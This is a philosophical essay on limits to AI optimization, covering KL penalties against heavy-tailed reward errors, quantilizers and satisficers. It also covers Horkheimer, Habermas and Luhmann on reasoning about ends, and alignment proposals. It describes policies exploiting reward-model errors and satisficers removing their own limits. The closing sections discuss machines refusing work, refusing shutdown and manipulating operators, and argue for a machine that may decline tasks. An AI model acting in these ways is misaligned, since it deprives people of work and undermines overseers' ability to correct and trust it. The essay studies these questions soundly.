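Sometimes a limit stays in place and stops limiting anything, as the KL penalty does in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues describe.

Suppose the reward overrates some of the base model's answers, and the chance that it overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Answers overrated by more than t points are then overrated by 1.5t points on average. A policy that gives such answers with probability 10/t, and otherwise answers like the base model, gains about 15 points of average reward however large t is.

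| Extreme errors above | How often the policy exploits them | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As t grows, the KL divergence falls toward zero and the gain stays the same. With a probability of 1,000/t instead of 10/t, the gain would be about 1,500 points, and the divergence would still fall toward zero.

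Real reward functions may not allow this. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 texts from a language model, and the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1 percent of the time would have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. Even if rewards were heavy-tailed, training might not find the harmful policies. But Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

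Developers can also limit optimization at inference time, when a finished model answers a question. A common method is to draw several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, so that drawing more answers means optimizing harder. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward, drawing too many can make the chosen answer worse. They propose a method that avoids this decline by using a different measure of departure from the base model, the χ² divergence:

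χ²(P‖D) = Σ [P(a) − D(a)]² / D(a).

This measure rises sharply when a policy makes a very rare answer more common, as the last column of the table shows. The gain from errors can never exceed √(χ² × V), where V is the variance of the errors under the base model. In the example V is 0.75, so a policy would need a χ² divergence of at least 300 to gain 15 points from errors. If V is infinite, the formula sets no limit on the gain.

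So other limits of this kind may still work. The KL penalty's failure shows that a limit has to measure the right thing to work, and a designer has to know something about the errors to choose that measure.

### Tasks with a sufficient level

A more direct test is to give a model a goal with a level that counts as enough and see whether it stops there. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in long-running simulations. Some tasks required the model to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. The models often did well at first, then began to push the quantity up without limit. When they had several goals to balance, they tended to pursue one and neglect the rest. Some runs went well to the end, but once a model started to fail in these ways, it usually didn't recover.

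Pihlakas and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are still biased toward unbounded pursuit of a single goal, even though they appear to understand the task. The models' early success does suggest that understanding wasn't the problem. But a language model tends to continue the pattern of the preceding text, so after dozens of similar moves it may repeat or exaggerate them without pursuing any goal. If so, the limit failed because the model was continuing a pattern, not because it reasoned its way around the limit, as Armstrong's satisficer might.

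One reason to prefer this explanation is that present models may not be maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli note that a reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the finished network will pursue reward in new situations. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained model almost surely falls short of its training objective because its network can't represent every function, its data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the best solution. But the model might still optimize strongly for something else.

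Thorstad likewise thinks it isn't obvious that artificial agents optimize goals as the usual arguments assume. He asked GPT-4o, an already outdated OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. The model refused, because its goal was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. It added aims that weren't in the instruction, which a strict maximizer of the stated goal would not do.

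This is weak evidence about behavior, because the model only had to describe what it would do. The models in the long simulations had to act many times in a row, and some of them stopped keeping to a limit they had previously followed. The two findings are compatible if present models have no settled goal that they maximize and also don't reliably keep to their limits.

### The price of holding back

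Even if an agent never removes its limit, the people who run it might. Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limiting the amount of optimization reduces performance too much. The quantilizer's cap shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to at most once in 1,000. To solve the problem half the time, it needs a q of 0.00002 or less, which raises the bound on expected harm from 100 times that of imitation to at least 50,000 times. The cap reduces performance much less on tasks that people already do well, but people most need a more capable machine for other tasks.

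Demski and Garrabrant see a temptation to raise a quantilizer's level of acceptable risk, because doing so will seem to improve its performance until it fails, possibly without warning. A company that has raised the level several times with good results will find it hard to argue for stopping.

Maier and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm, they argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit based on principle. They also argue that optimization favors systems that resist such limits, because restricting a system's autonomy rules out some high-scoring courses of action.

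Their case is strongest where failure would be irreversible, because developers then can't learn the right limit by trial and error. It is weaker as a claim about every system. Not knowing how much optimization causes serious harm is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system is close to that level. They think it plausible that strong optimization ends in serious harm by default, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails.

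### What a lasting limit would prove

Willem Fourie of Stellenbosch University suggests a reason why mild agents keep returning to the means that maximizers use. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) borrows Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that achieving a certain end requires certain conditions. People impose an end on an AI system much as a carpenter imposes one on the wood of a bed. A system that has to pursue that end for a long time will need things such as resources and its own continued operation. Fourie concludes that people should manage the tendency to seek these things instead of expecting to eliminate it.

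A modest goal has necessary conditions too. A machine that must keep 100 paperclips in a warehouse for a year has to keep running for that year. It needs less than a machine that must make as many paperclips as possible, but for the same reason. This supports the view that the two differ in degree.

Armstrong's satisficer also supports the view that satisficing is maximizing under a limit. Its turning into a maximizer isn't enough to show this, just as a monk who leaves his order to trade in grain doesn't show that prayer was a less intense form of trading. The satisficer's change is stronger evidence because nothing in its standard counts against the change. It counts paperclips on the same scale before and after, and loses only its reason to stop.

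Even if a limit lasted, the machine could still be a maximizer. Suppose a designer gives a machine one point for each paperclip up to 100, subtracts a point for each one beyond that, and subtracts a million if it ever builds or becomes a machine that ignores this rule. A machine that maximizes this score will protect the limit, because removing it would lower the score. Häggström's paperclip maximizer likewise rarely has reason to change its final goal. Similarly, the ropes that held Odysseus served his own plan to survive.

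An agent's reasons for keeping its limit are therefore better evidence than how long it keeps it. Suppose someone offers Slote's fairy-tale hero, who wished only for enough money, a drug that would make him want as much as he can get. A satisficer with the same standard could take it, since his family would still have enough. The hero might refuse because he thinks a life of endless striving is bad. A maximizer might also refuse if its utility function gave moderation enough weight. But the hero would have judged the desire the drug would give him, and others could ask him to defend that judgment.

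## Is another form of reason available, and could a machine have it?

The hero who refuses the drug must be able to say why endless striving is bad, and other people must be able to tell him he is wrong. Simon's account of reason does not allow such argument about final ends. Horkheimer wanted to allow it without returning to objective reason, the older belief that a rational order of the world fixes human aims.

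### Why Horkheimer did not go back

Shea (2021) explains in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums* that Horkheimer had distrusted such beliefs since the 1930s. He thought that theories of ultimate reality draw attention away from misery that people could relieve, and let a ruling class present its own wants as laws of nature. He also thought that nobody could have the knowledge these theories claim, because a finite mind cannot survey all of reality.

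By 1946 Horkheimer had come to think that reviving an old doctrine also damages it. In a lecture that year, he compares such revivals to artificial respiration and says that most of them help to dissolve the ideas they are meant to save. Someone who recommends belief in natural law because society needs it gives a subjective reason for the belief, because she is recommending it for its effects, and a different myth with the same effects would do just as well.

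According to Shea, Horkheimer wanted philosophers instead to show that supposedly eternal principles belong to particular times, and to compare a society's ideals with its conduct. If a country professes equality before the law but its courts treat the rich more gently than the poor, a critic can object without appealing to any cosmic order. The method works badly against a society that professes cruel ideals and lives up to them.

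### A critique without a standard

Jürgen Habermas worked as Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* recounts that Horkheimer thought Habermas a dangerous Marxist and tried to have him dismissed. The two later made peace, and Habermas took over Horkheimer's professorship.

He accused his teachers of a "totalizing self-critique of reason." If all reasoning serves self-preservation and control, then so does the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and a reader has no better grounds for believing the book than for believing what it attacks.

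The gap predates the 1940s. In his introduction to Habermas's *Legitimation Crisis* (1976), the translator Thomas McCarthy finds a circular argument in Horkheimer's early essays. Horkheimer held that art, religion and philosophy express a desire for freedom but also help preserve the existing order. To separate the two, he said, a critic needs an interest in a more rational future. A skeptic would ask why that interest is better than anyone else's, and Horkheimer only assumed that it was.

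His defenders think Habermas misread the later books. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* argues that Horkheimer and Adorno blamed the state of reason on some people's domination of others, so a society without domination could repair it. Pickford (2025), in *Reason and Self-Reflection in Dialectic of Enlightenment*, argues that the charge of self-contradiction depends on a particular view of what exercising reason involves.

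The first defense is convincing as a reading of the books, but it doesn't supply what Habermas found missing. Even if domination distorts people's thinking, a critic who knows this still has to work out which of her own conclusions are distorted, and for that she needs some idea of what good reasoning about ends looks like.

### Two farmers and a reservoir

Habermas looked for that idea in how people talk to one another. In *strategic* action, a person tries to influence others to get what she wants. In *communicative* action, she tries to reach an agreement with them based on reasons they can accept or reject. She may have other goals, but she pursues them only through that agreement.

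Suppose Ruth and Tom share a reservoir that will hold 100 units of water this summer. Ruth's farm is upstream. If they fail to agree, both will pump as fast as they can. Ruth will get 50 units and Tom 10, and the other 40 will go to waste.

They could bargain. If each values every unit equally, the best-known solution in bargaining theory, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal:

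(x − 50)(y − 10), with x + y = 100.

Each gains 20 units, so Ruth gets 70 and Tom gets 30. If Ruth first buys a bigger pump, she would get 60 without a deal and Tom would get nothing. The same formula then gives her 80, so she gains 10 units by strengthening her threat.

They could also argue about what would be fair. Tom says that his apple trees need 45 units to survive, that dead trees take ten years to replace, and that Ruth can replant her vegetables next spring. Habermas thinks a speaker who says something like this makes three claims at once, and Ruth can challenge any of them:

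- **Truth.** She can doubt that the trees need 45 units, and they can ask someone who knows about apples.
- **Rightness.** She can deny that preventing a lasting loss should come first. Perhaps her family built the dam, and she thinks that should count.
- **Sincerity.** She can ask if Tom would accept the same rule in a year when it favored her.

They might agree that the trees get their 45 units and that Tom gives Ruth part of his harvest in return for the use of the dam. Ruth could use the bigger pump to threaten Tom, but it doesn't help her justify a proposal to him.

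| How they settle it | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Race to pump | 50 | 10 |
| Bargain | 70 | 30 |
| Bargain after Ruth buys the bigger pump | 80 | 20 |
| Bargain when Ruth is content with 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Argue about what is fair | 55 | 45 |

In the fourth row, Ruth is a satisficer. She has the old pump and takes the first offer of at least 60 units. Tom does better against her than against a maximizer, and almost as well as he does by arguing. But his reasons play no part in her decision, since she checks only whether the offer reaches 60 units. He would get his 40 units whether he wanted them for apple trees or for a swimming pool. So a milder bargainer can be much easier to deal with and still treat the other person only as a source of water.

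Habermas accepts bargaining when people's interests conflict and no rule would suit everyone affected. A compromise is then the best they can do, but he regards it as fair only if the parties have roughly equal power. Ruth and Tom have unequal power even before she buys the new pump.

Ruth began the conversation thinking that the dam settled the matter and ended it thinking that it didn't. An economist could describe her final view by adding a taste for fairness to her utility function. But two utility functions, one for before and one for after, would not show whether she had learned something or been worn down. If she changed her mind because Tom's argument was better, she judged one of her own ends by reasons and found it inadequate. Neither of them needed a cosmic order, or a third aim that both farms served, to do this.

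### How much Habermas proved

Habermas held that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones, not the other way round. For example, if Ruth lies to Tom about a broken well to get more water, the lie works only if he thinks she is being honest.

This shows that liars depend on honest speakers, but not that strategic action in general depends on communication, since Ruth could just run her pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think his argument fails, partly because his definitions already assume the conclusion. One critic, Uwe Steinhoff, thinks that communication depends on strategic action instead. Joseph Heath disagrees with Steinhoff and argues that strategic reasoning alone cannot account for language.

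Critics also complain that Habermas treats strategic actors as selfish. A lawyer who bargains hard for a children's hospital acts strategically, though she wants nothing for herself. The critics are right, and their point makes the distinction clearer. Her bargaining is strategic because of how she treats the other side's reasons.

A more serious difficulty is that someone can understand a claim without accepting it. Tom can understand what Ruth means by "my family was here first" and still think it irrelevant. Habermas therefore needs a further argument that people who argue about a norm are committed to considering everyone it affects. He proposed a principle of universalization, under which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it. Ellmers (2021), in *Von der Geschichtsphilosophie zur Formalpragmatik*, argues that Habermas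 never succeeds in deriving this principle.

Habermas also needs a way to recognize a good agreement. He says that a real discussion sets aside every motive except the wish to reach an understanding. He admits that actual conversations rarely meet this condition, but says people must talk as if they did. Tom may give way because he is tired or Ruth's brother runs the bank. McCarthy points out that if nobody can tell a true consensus from a false one, Habermas has much the same problem as Horkheimer.

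I think the distinction holds even though the grander argument fails. People can usually tell a reason from a threat, even when they can't prove that everyone has to prefer reasons. They can often find a particular pressure on an agreement and remove it, for instance by asking someone other than the bank manager's sister to chair the meeting, even if they can't be sure that the agreement is then free of pressure. That is enough to make communicative reason a real alternative to instrumental reason, though it can't compel a person who refuses to argue.

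### Luhmann's systems

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that both sides were asking the wrong question. He started from organizations, which Simon had described as guiding their members by supplying the premises of their decisions. For example, a clerk who handles building permits checks each plan against rules that someone else wrote, without considering what would be best for the city, and the next office treats her approval as settled.

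Luhmann borrowed the idea of decision premises and applied it to ends in his 1968 book *Zweckbegriff und Systemrationalität* ("The Concept of Purpose and System Rationality"), which Mayntz (1971) reviews under the same title. Earlier theorists had treated an organization as if it were one large person with a goal and a set of means. Luhmann thought this failed, and asked instead what having a goal does for an organization. He answered that a goal makes a complicated world manageable. Any action has countless effects, but an agency that has decided its purpose is to build roads can concentrate on one effect and largely ignore the rest.

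The same device lets people avoid ranking everything they value. A city can build roads this year and parks the next without deciding how much park a mile of road is worth. Simon's job seeker also did without a common scale, but the city pursues its values one at a time.

For Luhmann, then, an end is a kind of means. According to Dorschel and Kettner's *Systemrationalität?*, he defined a system's rationality as its capacity to reduce complexity. One example is the charity now called the March of Dimes, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. Once a vaccine had brought the disease under control, the charity had largely achieved its purpose and could have closed, but in 1958 it turned to birth defects instead. This would be puzzling if an organization were only a means to its goal, but we would expect it if the goal is one of the ways an organization keeps itself going.

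But many new purposes would have kept the charity going, including bad ones. Mayntz objects that Luhmann's theory cannot explain why an organization adopts one purpose rather than another, or why it tries to survive at all. To explain that, she says, a sociologist has to look at what particular people did and wanted. The theory also doesn't help those people decide whether preventing birth defects was worth doing. Luhmann accepted this consequence. He thought modern people had stopped believing that ends could be true, and that only a formal notion of rationality was left.

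Habermas debated Luhmann in a 1971 book and rejected, in particular, Luhmann's view that a government is legitimate if citizens go along with its decisions without needing a motive. If the council cuts off Tom's water and he stops complaining, that meets Luhmann's condition. Habermas would ask whether the council could justify the cut to Tom.

In his later work, however, he accepts that markets and bureaucracies coordinate people through money and official power, without anyone having to agree on reasons. This is often a relief, since a shopper doesn't want to have to persuade the baker that she deserves bread. But these systems depend on families, friendships and public discussion, where people do settle things by talking, and he thinks the systems serve the common good only when they stand in the right relation to that part of life. On this view, Luhmann is right that much of modern life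 runs without argument, but he wrongly concludes that none of it needs argument.

### What reinforcement learning makes easy

AI builders have mostly worked within the means-end model. The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that their tools encourage this. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such an agent is therefore likely to be easier to align with moral theories that have the same structure, such as utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness.

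Other theories fit less well. Gabriel mentions satisficing views, on which people should have enough of certain goods, and quantilizers as a partial step in that direction. Rights are harder to accommodate, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would increase the total. Kantian theories and theories based on what people could agree to are the hardest, because an agent that follows them has to understand what a reason is and test it, for example by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Gabriel concludes that engineers may not be able to build the agent first and choose its values later, since the method they use may already favor some values over others.

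He was writing when few machines could discuss reasons at all. Present language models can do so fluently, but a model may state an excellent argument against an action and take the action anyway. A developer who has trained a model to produce arguments that people rate highly has, in Habermas's terms, rewarded it for strategic speech. That doesn't settle what the model has learned. Children also learn to give reasons partly because adults praise them for it, and many end up caring whether the reasons are good. The test is what the model does when acting on a sound objection would lower its rating.

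Researchers have given less thought to what values are than to how to train for them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. The sample exaggerates this somewhat, because they found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, all about training models on human preferences or feedback. Still, these are among the most cited papers in the field.

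### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want to drop maximizing as the standard for both people and machines. They argue that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, and that a machine's preferences can be consistent within a task without fitting one utility function overall. They also observe that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, which was Horkheimer's complaint.

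They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role. Suppose a client asks an AI accountant to hide some of his income. A system that matched his preferences would look for the best hiding place, while one that followed the norms of good accountancy would refuse, however much he wanted the income hidden and however mildly the system was optimizing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. On this part of the proposal, people weigh the reasons for ends and the machine serves what they decide. This still differs greatly from serving whatever the client wants, because the accountant's standards can reflect the interests of people the client would cheat.

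However, "negotiate" could describe either of the things Ruth and Tom might do. If a software company, its customers and a tenants' union write standards for an AI landlord together, the company may get its way because it can withdraw the product. Existing roles also carry old injustices, as the example of American landlords in 1950 shows. The proposal avoids these problems only to the extent that people with less power can make their reasons count.

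Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest building systems that reason about preferences in light of deeper principles. Such a system would do some of the weighing itself. But this is a research program, and they say they do not offer a decisive argument for any one of their claims.

### Recording why people value things

A ranking of preferences can show that someone puts her health before her career, but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) regard this omission as a basic fault and propose "thick models of value" that include the reasons. In one of their examples, a person looks after her health so that she can be there for her children.

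With that information, a machine could point out when a plan conflicts with its purpose, which it could not do from a list of preferences alone. Suppose she asks for the best possible training plan, and it would take up every evening until the children are in bed. A system that knew only that she ranked health highly would print the schedule, but one that knew why she wanted to be healthy could point out the conflict. This is close to McCarthy's objection to calling lobotomy a cure, and to the reasoning about ends that Richardson describes.

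The reasons matter even more when people disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. If we record only their preferences, we see opposite rankings, as if one group liked tea and the other coffee. Recording their reasons as well gives them something to discuss. For example, the first group might learn that threats are driving some speakers away, which is a loss by its own reasoning.

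So a system of this kind could weigh some ends against others, but it would still take its final ends, such as being there for the children, from its user. It would also need a rule for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate love and responsibility from addictions and passing fads, and they compare their models to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without telling them what to say. The comparison makes the task sound more neutral than it is, because a designer of such a system might have to decide whether a monk's fasting is devotion or illness. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

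### Written codes

Developers have meanwhile begun describing in ordinary language how a model should behave and training or instructing it accordingly, as Anthropic does with its constitution and OpenAI with its Model Spec. Some codes explicitly rank principles above finishing a task. According to THE Journal, Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 gives human control this priority, requiring a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

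In a ranking like this, no amount of success at the task makes up for breaking a higher rule, so it differs from ordinary maximizing in the same way as Elster's model of value-rational action. But a soldier can follow an absolute order without knowing whether it is a good one. Likewise, the model only has to comply with the code, because whoever wrote it has already judged the ends.

The model has to do more than that, because words don't settle every case. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator with a rule against slurs that bans members of a minority who have adopted a slur for themselves. To apply the rule well, the moderator would have to work out its purpose. A model that does this makes an end more exact, and could make it better or worse. Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too loose to guide such reasoning reliably, and that developers end up patching their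 codes after each failure. Hard cases would arise with thick models too, but people could at least check the AI's reading against a recorded purpose.

### A reasoning machine as an instrument

If one of these projects succeeds and a machine can weigh reasons for ends as well as a thoughtful person, a critical theorist would still ask who owns it and what they use it for. In his 1946 lecture, Horkheimer says that a scholar who protests against the use of his findings speaks as a citizen, not as a scientist. His profession has no place for the protest. A company could similarly let its machine reason about ethics with customers but never consult it about the company's plans.

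If five models disagree about whether to sell insurance that almost never pays out, the company could also buy the one that approves. That model might have reasoned sincerely, but the company would have chosen it for profit. Horkheimer made the same point about people who promote religion because it is wholesome, without asking whether it is true.

Edelman and colleagues partly agree. They describe how a person's wish for friendship becomes time spent on a platform, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue. They argue that improving the AI system will not be enough unless the institutions around it also change. The Institute for Social Ecology, speaking for Horkheimer and Adorno, would go further and say that reasoning will keep deteriorating until people stop dominating one another.

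This objection doesn't show that the machine's own reasoning would be instrumental. A company doctor works for her employer's benefit, but she can still judge that a worker is too ill to return. Her judgment is protected because she may refuse to approve the return, and someone else will take her side if the company fires her for refusing. A machine would need something like this power to refuse, which worries engineers.

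### Why an obedient machine might be safer

An engineer can reply that a machine which judges its own ends may judge them badly, and that people may then be unable to correct it. A machine that can refuse to rob pensioners because it thinks robbery is wrong can also refuse to be switched off because it thinks its work is too important.

The worry applies even to a machine with good judgment. Suppose the machine is right in nine out of ten disagreements with its operators. Let the harm from wrongly overruling it be 1, and the harm from wrongly letting it proceed be L. If it always defers, the average harm per disagreement is 0.9. If it never defers, the average is 0.1 × L. Deferring is better whenever L is more than 9, and an irreversible mistake may be thousands of times worse than a missed opportunity.

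But the calculation depends on the operators being mistaken only in small ways. Horkheimer's example was a powerful group that finds it profitable to set up a dictatorship. If a perfectly obedient machine served such a group, its obedience would lead to the irreversible disaster, because it would help them as readily as anyone else and replace the clerks and soldiers who might have refused.

An intermediate arrangement avoids the worst of both by allowing the machine to object, explain why, and decline to take part, but not to resist being shut down or pursue a plan of its own. In the insurance company, it could refuse to sell the policy, as the 30 clerks did, but it could not empty the company's accounts to pay the pensioners back. Refusals can also do harm, for instance if a machine that runs a hospital's ventilators stops in the middle of the night, so the machine would have to make some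 refusals before the work starts.

Habermas's account gives a reason to think that this would not cripple the machine's reasoning. He pictures reason as a discussion in which people must give each other arguments, rather than as a single mind working out the right answer and imposing it. Ruth may be sure she is right about the water, but she still has to give Tom an argument, and he may say no. The engineer mainly fears a machine that judges ends alone, and a machine that took part in discussion on these terms would judge them together with people.

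The machine would have to take part without manipulating anyone, which is harder to secure than obedience to a rule against resisting shutdown. A very persuasive machine could obey every such rule and still talk its operators into whatever served its goals, while they believed they had agreed freely. McCarthy's question about how to tell a true consensus from a false one would then be a practical problem for whoever decides how much the machine may do.
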